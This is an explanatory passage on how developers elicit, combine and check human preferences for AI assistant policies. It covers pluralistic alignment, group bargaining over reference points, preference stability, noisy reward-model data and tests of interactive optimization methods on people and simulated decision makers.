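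A developer can still discard a policy that another policy beats on every value, provided that everyone accepts the scores. Answers are harder to interpret when they come from several people. Someone who contradicts their own earlier answer may have made a mistake or changed their mind, but two people who contradict each other may both be reporting their preferences correctly, and more questions won't remove that conflict. Deciding when to stop asking is also harder, because one person may be satisfied with an option that another rejects.

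### Three aims

The developer first has to decide how to use the answers. They could look for one compromise for everybody, give each group the behaviour that suits it, or build a system that presents several views and lets users judge for themselves.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on *pluralistic alignment*, which treats disagreement as something to represent instead of noise to average away. They distinguish three kinds, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

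- *Steerable pluralism* means following a specified perspective faithfully. If a user tells the system to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers from that priority.
- *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of views that people support. The system describes the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so do the system's answers.

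A single compromise is none of these. Wu and Bodhwani accept that broad agreement and the welfare of the worst-off group can be valuable goals, but pursuing either one doesn't necessarily preserve the range of disagreement.

Each kind of pluralism also needs its own test. A steerable system may change its answers a lot when told to speak for a group, but only by exaggerating a stereotype. An Overton system should cover most of the views that people support without inventing others. A distributional system can match a whole population and still misrepresent every group in it. For example, if 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group choose an option, a model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups but still gets the overall 50 per cent right.

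The best aim depends partly on who bears the consequences. Two people can have different assistants if each assistant affects only its own user, but they can't have different rules for allocating the same donated heart. Most assistants fall in between, because a permissive assistant could help its user hurt someone else. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust a model only within limits that the community sets. A developer could set a minimum for harm avoidance that applies to everyone, then let each user choose among the policies that meet it.

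### One compromise for two people

Suppose the developer needs a single policy, but Person A asks for (75, 35) and Person B for (40, 65). The table applies the max-min rule, the simplest form of the achievement function, to each person's targets, then combines the results in two ways. The last column instead applies the rule once, to the average of the two reference points, (57.5, 50).

| Policy | Person A | Person B | Average score | Worse-off person's score | Score for averaged reference point |
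|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | −15 | −45 | −30 | −45 | −30 |
| P2 | −5 | −27 | **−16** | −27 | −12 |
| P3 | −25 | −15 | −20 | **−25** | **−7.5** |
| P4 | −37 | −2 | −19.5 | −37 | −19.5 |
| P5 | −55 | −20 | −37.5 | −55 | −37.5 |

If each person were asked alone, A would get P2 and B would get P4. Maximizing the average score selects P2, which leaves B 27 points short on harm avoidance. Maximizing the worse-off person's score selects P3, as does averaging their reference points.

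Elicitation does not settle which rule is fair. Even if A and B answered every question perfectly, the developer would still have to choose between P2 and P3. One could argue for P2 because moving there from P3 improves A's score by 20 and lowers B's by only 12, or for P3 because it limits how badly anyone does. Both arguments assume that a shortfall of 10 points matters as much to A as to B, and neither person's answers can show whether it does.

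*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where common fairness rules pick different points on the same Pareto front. One rule minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. Another minimizes the largest *regret*, the gap between what a group gets and the best it could have had. The rule in the paper's title measures how far each group moves from a *disagreement point*, the outcome if nobody agrees, towards its own best outcome. It then maximizes the smallest of these relative improvements.

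In the example, this rule favours whoever likes the existing policy. If the developer will keep P1 unless A and B agree, P2 gives A all the possible improvement and B 42 per cent of it. P3 would leave A worse off than no agreement, so the rule selects P2. If the default is P5 instead, the rule selects P4. A and B therefore have reason to argue about the default before they discuss the policies.

Averaging people's weights, as the heart transplant researchers did, can also give a strange compromise. Ruth's weights were 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harm avoidance, and Omar's were the reverse. The average is 0.5 on each, which ties P1 and P5 for first place with 55 each, even though P1 is Omar's last choice and P5 is Ruth's.

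### Bargaining over reference points

Group methods in decision analysis often let the members adjust their requests instead of applying a formula once. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, proposes a procedure in which each member names a full reference point. Each round has two steps:

1. The computer finds a Pareto optimal option for each member's reference point, and another for the average of all the reference points. It shows everyone the results.
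2. Each member moves their reference point towards the group's result by at least an agreed fraction of the distance. If anyone refuses, the group has reached a deadlock.

Suppose A and B agree to move their reference points halfway to the group result each time. The first group result is P3, so A moves from (75, 35) to (62.5, 42.5), and B moves from (40, 65) to (45, 57.5). The new average is (53.75, 50), which selects P3 again. After one more move, A's and B's own reference points both select P3. But the procedure required them to move, so this doesn't show that either of them has come to prefer P3.

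Wierzbicki proves that a modified version converges if nobody refuses to move and a mixture of any two attainable outcomes is also attainable. He also considers how to divide any surplus beyond the group's targets. One formula, based on John Nash's work on bargaining, maximizes the product of the members' gains. It ranks gains of 10 and 10 above gains of 18 and 4, although the second pair has the larger total. Another maximizes the total gain but guarantees each member a minimum share.

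A group can deadlock because a member feels that they lost out by making a modest first request while others asked for more. The group can then start again with new reference points or bring in a mediator. A harder case is a "dissident", who objects to equal treatment because they could influence the result more by acting alone. If the dissident is willing to cooperate, the computer can estimate what they would achieve by making their own decisions, guarantee them that level, and optimize the rest. If the dissident won't cooperate, the computer can simulate a contest to show them how much they could lose. The group has to agree on the model for these simulations before negotiations start.

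These remedies suit companies or ministries that control part of the outcome. Wierzbicki mentions an application to planning the Finnish forestry industry. Ordinary users of an AI assistant have much less to bargain with, since they can usually only complain or stop using it.

*Reference point approach for multiple decision makers* (2005) gives a group information instead of requiring concessions. For each option on a list, the method charts the reference points that would make it the preferred one. With the max-min rule and the five policies, only the gap between the two targets matters:

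| Helpfulness target minus harm avoidance target | Policy selected |
|---|---|
| Above 50 | P1 |
| 12 to 50 | P2 |
| −12 to 12 | P3 |
| −50 to −12 | P4 |
| Below −50 | P5 |

A's gap is 40 and B's is −25. To support P3, A would have to change their gap by 28 points and B by 13. The chart shows that P3 would require a larger change from A, but not which of them should change.

When there are too many options to list, the group also needs a way to search them. *Reference Point Based Multi-Objective Algorithms for Group Decisions* extends evolutionary algorithms to groups that want one decision everyone is willing to accept.

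### Improving everyone's position together

NAUTILI is a group version of the NAUTILUS approach, which starts from a poor point and improves every objective. *How to use the NAUTILI method*, a guide to the interactive optimization software package DESDEO, describes the steps. Each member names a reference point. The computer averages the directions from the current point to those points, then takes a step in the average direction. Members don't normally see each other's preferences. Any member can call a vote on going back, and the group decides beforehand how many votes are needed for it to pass.

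Suppose A and B start from (20, 20) and choose two steps. Their average direction leads to P3, and the first step takes them halfway, to (35, 35). Both values have improved, and both people can still reach their favourites, P2 and P4. The second step takes them to P3 and rules out both favourites. The method has postponed the conflict without resolving it, though the delay may keep people talking.

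In the guide's example, five forest owners choose a management plan, and one objective is the value of the timber they harvest. No plan can yield more than about 74,000 euros. Four owners ask for between 22,000 and 50,005 euros, but the fifth asks for 290,000, which may be a typing mistake. That request raises the average target to about 83,000 euros, more than the forest can yield. The group ends with a harvest worth 40,683 euros.

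The owners then vote to return to the third of their five steps. The fifth owner asks for 30,000 euros from timber, and the final harvest is worth 28,493 euros. The timber request doesn't account for the whole difference, because other targets changed too, including two impossibly high targets for the value of the standing forest. DESDEO also offers an alternative to the average, which chooses the group's reference point so that the least satisfied member does as well as possible.

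### One policy for each group

If people don't need to share a policy, the developer can look for groups with similar preferences. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues present SVSL-P, a method that learns one grounding for the whole society, along with a set of weights and a matching policy for each group.

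People compare pairs of trajectories on each value separately, then say which they prefer overall. The computer alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their answers and adjusting the grounding and the weights to fit the answers better. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes weights as input and asks people to compare new trajectories from this policy. People answer only for themselves, whereas Mu and colleagues' method needs answers under many different weights.

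The researchers use two measures to judge the groups. *Representativeness* measures how well the groups' weights reproduce their members' preferences. If $d_j$ is the share of person $j$'s comparisons that their group's weights get wrong, and there are $n$ people, it equals

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j$$

*Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. A low value suggests that there are more groups than necessary.

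Suppose Mei joins Ruth and Omar, with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harm avoidance. Ruth and Omar rank the five policies in opposite orders, so they disagree on all 10 pairs. Mei differs from Ruth only on P3 and P4. With everyone in one group, representativeness is at most 0.67. Putting Mei in Ruth's group and Omar in another raises it to 0.97, with a conciseness of 1. Giving Mei her own group raises representativeness to 1 but reduces conciseness to 0.1, because two of the three groups are now almost the same. SVSL-P balances the measures by minimizing

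$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

which gives priority to representativeness.

The researchers tested SVSL-P in two simulated environments, running each method 10 times. In the firefighters' high-rise, 15 agents balanced professionalism against proximity. In the other environment, 28 agents differed on how a car should balance reaching its destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. The table compares SVSL-P with a version of Mu and colleagues' method and with an earlier method that learns from a fixed set of answers. *Coherence* measures how well the learned grounding agrees with people's judgments about each value, averaged over the values.

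| Environment | Method | Representativeness | Conciseness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Fixed answers | 0.915 | 0.163 | 0.859 |
| Firefighters | Mu and colleagues | 0.922 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.049 | 0.959 |
| Car | Fixed answers | 0.771 | 0.051 | 0.695 |
| Car | Mu and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.031 | 0.761 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.044 | 0.839 |

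SVSL-P represented the agents best in both environments, using four or five groups for the firefighters and four to six for the car. The method with fixed answers had the highest conciseness, but it found too few groups and its policies performed very badly. The grounding it learned fit the recorded comparisons but did not generalize to new behaviour. This result supports asking further questions while the policy trains.

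The match between groups and policies was less exact. In the firefighters' environment, only 47 per cent of the groups' weights led to a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, though the others came close. SVSL-P also sometimes gave the same policy to two groups with different preferences. The agents' real preferences were weighted sums, as the method assumes, so the tests can't show how SVSL-P would treat someone whose favourite is an unsupported option such as P2.

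### Whether people mean the same thing

SVSL-P also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. The researchers argue that this holds in many settings, such as medicine. The tests did not cover disagreement about meaning, because all the agents in a simulated society shared one grounding.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale provide evidence against the assumption for AI assistants. They analysed 1,500 answers from the PRISM dataset, in which people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. Friendliness and helpfulness came next with 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness with 22 per cent each.

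Most people who asked for truthfulness only used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained further meant different things by it. Some wanted the assistant to collect information from all sides so that they could form their own opinion. Others wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some wanted the assistant to include unpopular claims, without "political correctness". An answer that reports only the expert consensus could score highly for truthfulness with people who wanted that consensus, and badly with those who wanted all sides or unpopular claims.

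People also disagreed about whether some features are desirable. About 15 per cent mentioned how human the assistant should seem. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to be more human, 33 per cent rejected this, and the rest had mixed feelings. A score that treats more human-like behaviour as better for everyone would therefore be wrong for some users. About 11 per cent mentioned safety restrictions, of whom 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Many answers also depended on context, such as a request that the assistant never sound human unless the user asks it to.

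These figures show what people thought of first in answers that averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. The answers were also hard to classify, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The different accounts of truthfulness are stronger evidence than the exact percentages because they come from respondents' own explanations.

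A developer could test whether people share a grounding by asking several of them to compare policies on one value at a time. However, a high average coherence can hide a disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Omar accept the testers' scores for harm avoidance, but Ines counts refusing urgent medical advice as harm, so she ranks P5 below P4 and level with P3. She disagrees with the testers on two of the 10 pairs, so the average coherence of the three is still 0.93, even though she means something different by harm and her disagreement changes which policy she wants.

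Low coherence doesn't prove disagreement either. SVSL-P reached a coherence of only 0.75 for the comfort of the car ride, even though every agent had the same grounding. The developer should therefore look at each person's answers on each value, repeat some questions to measure random error, and ask people to explain any consistent differences. If some people take truthfulness to mean expert consensus and others take it to mean a range of views, the developer can score the two separately, so that people can disagree about how important each one is.

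### Answers meant to influence the result

People may also exaggerate when they know that the developer will combine their answers with others'. Suppose the developer averages A's and B's reference points. If B asks for (20, 90) instead of (40, 65), the average becomes (47.5, 62.5), which selects P4, B's real favourite. If A responds by asking for (90, 20), the average becomes (55, 55), which selects P3, the same policy as if both had been honest. But the developer now has a misleading record of what A and B want.

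A rule that protects the worse-off person rewards a different exaggeration. If B adds 25 points to both targets and asks for (65, 90), B's score falls by 25 for every policy. B now looks worse off than A under P3, and the rule selects P4. Raising both targets equally has no effect on the other two rules, because it doesn't change the gap between B's targets or the differences between B's scores. Sincere high targets have the same effect as exaggerated ones, so the rule can favour people with high expectations over people who have learned to expect little.

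The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result in social choice theory (the study of how groups can combine preferences), applies to voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people can rank them in any order, every such rule either lets one person decide the winner or sometimes rewards someone for submitting a false ranking.

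The five policies run from the most helpful to the most cautious, and A and B each like a policy less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The theorem doesn't apply when preferences follow certain patterns, such as this one. Suppose Person C joins them, with P3 as a favourite. The developer can ask each person for their favourite and choose the *median*, the one in the middle. A names P2, B names P4 and C names P3, so the median is P3. B gains nothing by naming P5, because the median would still be P3.

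The median also limits the effect of extreme requests like the fifth forest owner's. But it ignores how strongly people feel, and it requires options that everyone can place in the same order, which is often impossible with three or more values. Without such an order, majority votes can form a cycle in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

Interactive sessions may make it easier to answer strategically, because people can see how the result changes and adjust their next request. NAUTILI makes this harder by hiding members' preferences from each other. Some negotiation software penalizes members who seem to be manipulating the result, but it could also penalize people who sincerely hold unusual views. Developers have had little chance to learn how serious a problem strategic answering is for AI assistants. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and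 Hale, nobody has yet applied the recent work on social choice and pluralistic alignment to widely available models.

### People who are left out

All these rules combine only the answers that a developer has collected. Suppose half of the people affected by an assistant agree with A and half with B, but nine of the 10 people in the sample agree with A. The developer can correct the imbalance by giving the tenth person's answer nine times the weight. If all 10 agree with A, no weighting can represent the half who agree with B. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that when a system combines models that each represent a perspective, changing the models' weights can't bring back a perspective that none of them represents.

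Giving every perspective equal weight can also skew the result. If a developer splits B's perspective into two similar versions, B's side gains influence although nobody has changed their mind. Voting theorists have studied the same problem with near-identical candidates, and call a rule *independent of clones* if adding such candidates doesn't affect which side wins.

The PRISM sample is more varied than most, but it consists of English-speaking crowdworkers, with few people from Africa or South America. The heart transplant study lost nearly half of its participants before they finished. A table of average weights would not show either problem.

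Dividing people into finer groups can reveal differences that an average hides, but it leaves fewer answers from each group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how many people are in each group and including questions on which the groups agree, because a system may otherwise produce differences between them that don't exist.

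## Checking that the elicited preferences are right

When a session ends at P2, the developer knows that the decision maker was willing to stop there, but not that P2 is right for them. What "right" means depends on whether they had a preference before the session began.

### Measuring preferences or helping to form them

Some researchers assume that people already have a value function and that elicitation measures it. On this view, an answer is right if it agrees with that function, so two good methods should lead the same person to the same policy. If the decision maker chooses P4 over P2 on Monday and P2 over P4 on Friday, at least one answer is a mistake.

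Others think that people form many of their preferences while answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of evidence for this view. People sometimes choose one option but rate the rejected one higher. They respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart, as if they had no opinion to report.

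If the decision maker had no preference between P2 and P4 before the session, the developer has nothing to compare the result with. The developer can still check whether the decision maker had the relevant information, whether trivial details of the procedure changed the result, and whether the decision maker still agrees with it later. By these criteria, the switch from P4 to P2 could be an improvement, for example if the decision maker read some of P4's refusals on Wednesday.

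Both views can be true of the same person. Most people surely have a firm opinion on whether an assistant should help build a bomb, but few think about P2 and P3 until someone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore distinguish four types of answer. A *genuine preference* tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings. A *constructed preference* depends on what the question brings to mind. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it, and a *measurement artifact* comes from a misread task or a badly designed question.

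### Practical checks

The developer can run the following checks whichever view they hold.

| Check | In the example | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question | Compare P2 with P3 again in another session | The policies are nearly equal to this person, or they have no settled preference |
| Hold back some answers | Predict the choice between P3 and P4 from the other answers | The preference model is too simple, or the answers are unreliable |
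| Look for contradictions | P2 over P3, P3 over P4, but P4 over P2 | A slip, a change of mind, or a preference that no value function can represent |
| Change the order or wording | Swap the policies' places on the screen | The person is responding to the presentation |
| Change the starting point | Begin from P5 instead of P3 | Anchoring, or a dislike of losses |
| Bring back a rejected option | Show P3 beside P2 without saying which one they chose | They have learned something since rejecting P3, or rejected it only because of where they were |
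| Wait | Ask a week later whether they would still choose P2 | They stopped because they were tired or short of time, or their situation has changed |

None of these checks can show that people mean the same thing by a value. Ines counts refusing urgent medical advice as harm, and she would pass every check even if other people did not.

### How often people repeat their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* indicates how many failures to expect. In the larger of its two experiments, the researchers analysed the answers of 52 people who compared kidney patients in up to 10 sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. People gave their own usual answer over 99 per cent of the time on the three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on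 all six pairs.

People most likely gave inconsistent answers because they found the two patients hard to choose between. They were less consistent when their estimated weights gave the patients similar scores. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

Suppose that, when asked about P2 and P3, the decision maker gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers will then agree only 76 per cent of the time, so the developer can conclude little from a single contradiction. If the developer asks three times and takes the majority answer, it will match the usual answer about 95 per cent of the time.

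Close calls are the most informative questions, so the developer can't avoid them. The cutting-plane method in the heart transplant study, for example, uses questions about profiles that would tie under plausible weights. Efficient questioning therefore relies heavily on the answers people are least likely to repeat, so those questions are worth asking again. A developer who wavers because P2 and P3 are equally good to them loses nothing by picking either one, but the assistant's users may care a great deal about the choice.

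Repeated questions can also expose non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

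These proportions partly depend on definitions. The researchers call an inconsistent rating a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting is almost certain to count as one. The cases still show that a reward model can receive very different scores from the same person for identical text.

### What prediction can and can't show

A preference model that predicts held-out answers has captured something about the person, but its accuracy should be judged against how often people repeat their own answers. If they do so 86 per cent of the time on hard questions, even a perfect model of their usual choices would score only 86 per cent on those questions. The transplant study had no such benchmark for its model's 75.8 per cent accuracy.

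For another benchmark, the kidney researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average, and models of different people on 73 per cent. Over half of the disagreement between models of the same person may come from fitting each model to a small number of answers, because when a program answered the same questions by following fixed rules, the models of its sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

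A reward model's accuracy can also stay high when errors in the preference data have weakened the model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the comparisons. Swapping 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. Accuracy measures only which answer gets the higher reward, not by how much. The preferred answer's average lead in reward halved when Wu swapped about 16 per cent of the comparisons for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Errors in close comparisons did the most harm. Swapping the closest 30 per cent of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact.

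### Contradictions and changes of wording

The timing of contradictions helps to explain them. If the first half of a session fits one value function and the second half fits another, the person has probably changed their mind. If contradictions occur throughout, they are more likely to be mistakes. The developer should also try a more flexible model before attributing contradictions to the person. No weighted sum fits the preferences of the decision maker who preferred P2 to both P1 and P5, but a nonlinear additive function can.

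How the developer raises a contradiction matters too. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, warn that difficult questions can make people think their judgements are less coherent than they had believed. Some find this so distressing that they reject the whole analysis. A developer could show the person the two answers together and ask which one to keep.

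Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, and in 16.7 per cent of cases an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

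Discarding the answers of inconsistent people can change the results without making them more accurate. In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, mostly because the consistent annotators gave higher ratings, by 13 points on average. Someone who rates almost everything 100 will look very consistent, so the filter could favour strict annotators over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

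### Why people stop

Korhonen and Wallenius distinguish *mathematical convergence*, in which a method provably approaches the best option, from *behavioural convergence*, in which the person no longer wants to continue. They call quitting too early *premature stopping*. In one experiment, people repeatedly made cyclic choices (A over B, B over C and C over A), yet settled on an option unexpectedly quickly.

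Kaliszewski (2025), in *Bounded rationality and multicriteria decision aiding*, argues that people become readier to accept whatever option they currently have as time and money run out. He advised a bank that was buying software to calculate its risks. The bank spent 11 months defining the problem, agreeing on criteria and checking three vendors' offers. The directors spent four hours seeing how different weights changed the winning offer, after which the board decided in private.

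He also cites an argument he made earlier with a colleague, that options with high trade-offs are psychologically unstable. If a person could have gained a lot on one value by giving up very little of another, they may keep wondering whether they should have. A return visit after a week gives these doubts time to appear. The visit would be most useful if the decision maker had read some of P2's real answers in the meantime, since otherwise they may just remember that they chose P2 and choose it again.

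### Testing the methods on people

The checks so far concern one person's answers. Finding out whether a method generally works requires comparing it with others. *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* (Wallenius, 1975) compared the method of Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg with STEM and with simple trial and error. Business students and managers from industry used them to plan production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company. Trial and error is a demanding baseline, because a method that asks difficult questions is worthwhile only if people do better with it than by trying things out.

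Buchanan's *An experimental evaluation of interactive MCDM methods and the decision making process* (1994) examined three methods in an experiment in which 24 management students solved two very different problems. Preferences among the methods varied significantly. The study also considered how people arrive at a final choice, on the grounds that a good method should help them learn about their own preferences as well as produce a solution.

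A related experiment, *Experimental consideration of preference in decision making under certainty*, tested whether the value functions from different techniques agree with people's own overall rankings. University students worked on a problem with three objectives. An interactive method and SMART, which asks people to state their preferences explicitly as ratings and weights, both matched the students' rankings significantly better than the other techniques. The students preferred the interactive method, which directed them less. The agreement is encouraging, but people's overall rankings may be as unreliable as their answers to elicitation questions.

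In a more recent experiment at the University of Málaga, 164 economics and business students balanced social, economic and environmental objectives using the reference point method, NIMBUS, or E-NAUTILUS. In E-NAUTILUS, people improve every objective at each step. Each student used only one method, so the researchers could ask many questions about it without tiring the students.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point method |
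|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1–7) | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
| Stopped because they had found a satisfactory option | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Final option was similar to what they had imagined | 41% | 39% | 13% |
| Some options surprised them | 69% | 43% | 64% |
| Restarted the session | 9% | 43% | 18% |
| Average time (minutes) | 16.1 | 14.1 | 13.5 |

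Students found E-NAUTILUS the least tiring, although they spent the longest on it. This supports the claim that people find the search less tiring when they don't have to make trade-offs during it. NIMBUS users were the most frustrated but also the most confident in their final choice. The researchers suggest using a method like E-NAUTILUS while people explore and one like NIMBUS when they are ready to refine their choice.

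The experiment measured how people felt about their choices, not whether the choices were good. A method could make people confident just by showing them few alternatives. NIMBUS users reported the fewest surprises, which might mean they understood the problem well or saw less of it. The students also had nothing at stake, and the researchers would like to repeat the experiment with real decision makers.

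Such experiments are still scarce compared with new methods. In *Behavioural issues in MCDM* (1996) and a later version of the paper, Korhonen and Wallenius complained that research on how people actually decide had barely influenced multicriteria decision making. They listed neglected questions without answering them. Kaliszewski quotes their demand that analysts ask decision makers only for information "that they can reliably furnish".

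### Programs that stand in for people

Researchers more often test their methods on an *artificial decision maker*, a program that answers in place of a person. *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (Chen, Miettinen and colleagues, 2023) proposes one because thorough tests with people may cost too much. *Comparing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization methods with an artificial decision maker* (Afsar, Ruiz and Miettinen, 2021) applies the idea to evolutionary methods. Other studies build on the "machine decision maker" that López-Ibáñez and Knowles introduced in 2015.

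An artificial decision maker usually has a hidden value function $U$. To simulate noise, the researchers add a random error each time it judges an option, so it chooses $a$ over $b$ when

$$U(a) + e_a > U(b) + e_b$$

The value function from the first section, the lower score plus a tenth of the sum, gives P3 a value of 60 and P2 and P4 48.8 each. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the program chooses P3 over P2 about 79 per cent of the time and chooses between P2 and P4 at random, so its choices, like a person's, are least consistent when the values are close.

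Researchers can simulate a bias by letting the program care about something that the optimizer can't see, such as honesty when the table has no honesty column. For *preference drift*, a gradual or sudden change in what the person wants, they can change the value function partway through. One technique mixes the scores of two objectives before the program judges them,

$$\tilde f_1 = (1-\gamma)f_1 + \gamma f_2, \qquad \tilde f_2 = (1-\gamma)f_2 + \gamma f_1$$

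where $\gamma$ ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the two objectives swap roles). A program that cares only about helpfulness normally gives P1 90 and P5 20. With $\gamma = 0.75$ it gives P1 37.5 and P5 72.5, so its favourite is now P5.

These programs let researchers repeat a test thousands of times and measure exactly how far the result is from the best option. A method that fails with a perfectly consistent program is unlikely to do better with people, but one that succeeds may still fail with them. As with ParetoChat's simulated user, the right answer exists before the session starts, so the test assumes that elicitation measures preferences that already exist. Unlike a person, the program doesn't misunderstand questions, get bored, or learn from what it sees, and its designers often give it the kind of value function that their method assumes.

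### Detecting a change in what matters

*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial decision maker to test a method meant to detect changes in preferences. The method extends BC-EMO, which learns a value function with a support vector machine. At each of nine interactions, the decision maker ranks five options. The computer then checks which objectives help explain the ranking. It keeps optimizing those, may drop the others to save computation, and adds any relevant objective it had been ignoring.

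If the latest ranking depends on an objective that the computer wasn't optimizing, the computer treats this as a change in preferences and discards all earlier rankings. The researchers compared this rule with keeping every ranking and with using only the latest one. They changed the preferences once, at the third interaction, and tested values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Selective discarding gave the best final options, and using only the latest ranking gave the worst. A single ranking of five options is apparently too little to learn from, but earlier rankings can mislead once preferences have changed.

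By the fourth interaction, the method had also usually found the two objectives that mattered, out of as many as 20, and was optimizing only about four in total. The final options were slightly better than when the computer learned preferences without checking which objectives mattered, with an average value of up to 0.893 compared with 0.871.

But dropping objectives is dangerous when they represent human values. If all five policies on the screen are equally honest, the ranking can't show that the decision maker cares about honesty. The computer could then stop optimizing honesty and return a less honest policy in the next round. Shavarani and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their tests and reduced it by adding a little random noise to identical scores. A developer would do better to keep the objective and ask the decision maker about it directly.

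The rule also misses some changes of mind because it reacts only when a new objective becomes relevant. If someone who cares about both helpfulness and harm avoidance began to put much more weight on harm avoidance, the rule wouldn't detect it. The simulated change also happened at a fixed time, whatever options the program had been given, whereas people change their minds because of what they see.

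### Scoring a whole session

Researchers also need to score the options that a method finds for a given set of answers. A common measure is the *hypervolume*, which with two objectives is the area covered by all the pairs of scores that at least one option matches or beats. Measured from (0, 0), P2 alone covers 70 × 38 = 2,660, while P1 and P5 together cover 3,200. A method that finds only P1 and P5 therefore scores higher than one that finds only P2, even if the decision maker wants P2.

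Aghaei Pour (2022), in *Preference-based Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, notes that nobody had designed a measure specifically for interactive methods. He identifies 13 properties such a measure should have and develops PHI, the *preference-based hypervolume indicator*. PHI takes the decision maker's reference points into account, so an option can count for or against a method. It also assesses the learning and decision phases separately, because a wide range of options helps someone who is exploring but distracts someone choosing between two similar policies.

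PHI can show whether a method responds well to a person's requests. It doesn't check the requests themselves, so a method could score highly while following targets that the person had misunderstood.

### Explaining how answers led to a result

People can correct such misunderstandings more easily if they know how their answers affected the results. *Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability* (Misitano, 2024) presents three methods for this. One of them, R-XIMO, helps people understand how their preferences affected the options they got. It uses *SHAP values*, which divide the credit for a result among its causes by averaging how much the result changes when each cause is added.

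Suppose the decision maker asks for (80, 45), gets P2 under the max-min rule, and wonders why harm avoidance is only 38. The developer compares this request with a neutral one of (50, 50), which gives P3. Changing only the harm avoidance target from 50 to 45 still gives P3, while changing only the helpfulness target from 50 to 80 gives P2. The helpfulness target therefore accounts for the whole 12-point drop in harm avoidance, whichever target is changed first.

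This shows the decision maker which target to change. Raising the harm avoidance target back to 50 wouldn't help, but lowering the helpfulness target to 55 would return P3. They can also say if they never meant to insist on 80.

Misitano's INFRINGER models a person's preferences with rules, and XLEMOO uses rules to describe the features shared by the options that suit that person. People can read these rules and object to them, but the rules can mislead in the same way as the decision tree that seemed to favour heavier cars.

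### Learning or manipulation

Interactive methods are supposed to change people's minds, so a developer can't treat every change as a fault. A change looks like learning if new information caused it and the person would probably have reached the same view in another way. It looks like manipulation if it depends on something irrelevant, such as which policy they saw first or what the system told them they wanted.

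Asking people why they changed their minds isn't a reliable way to check their preferences. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps. They often defended the rejected answer, sometimes citing details that appeared only in that answer, and these explanations were as long as the explanations of their real choices. Wu also cites experiments in which undetected swaps changed people's later choices and voting intentions.

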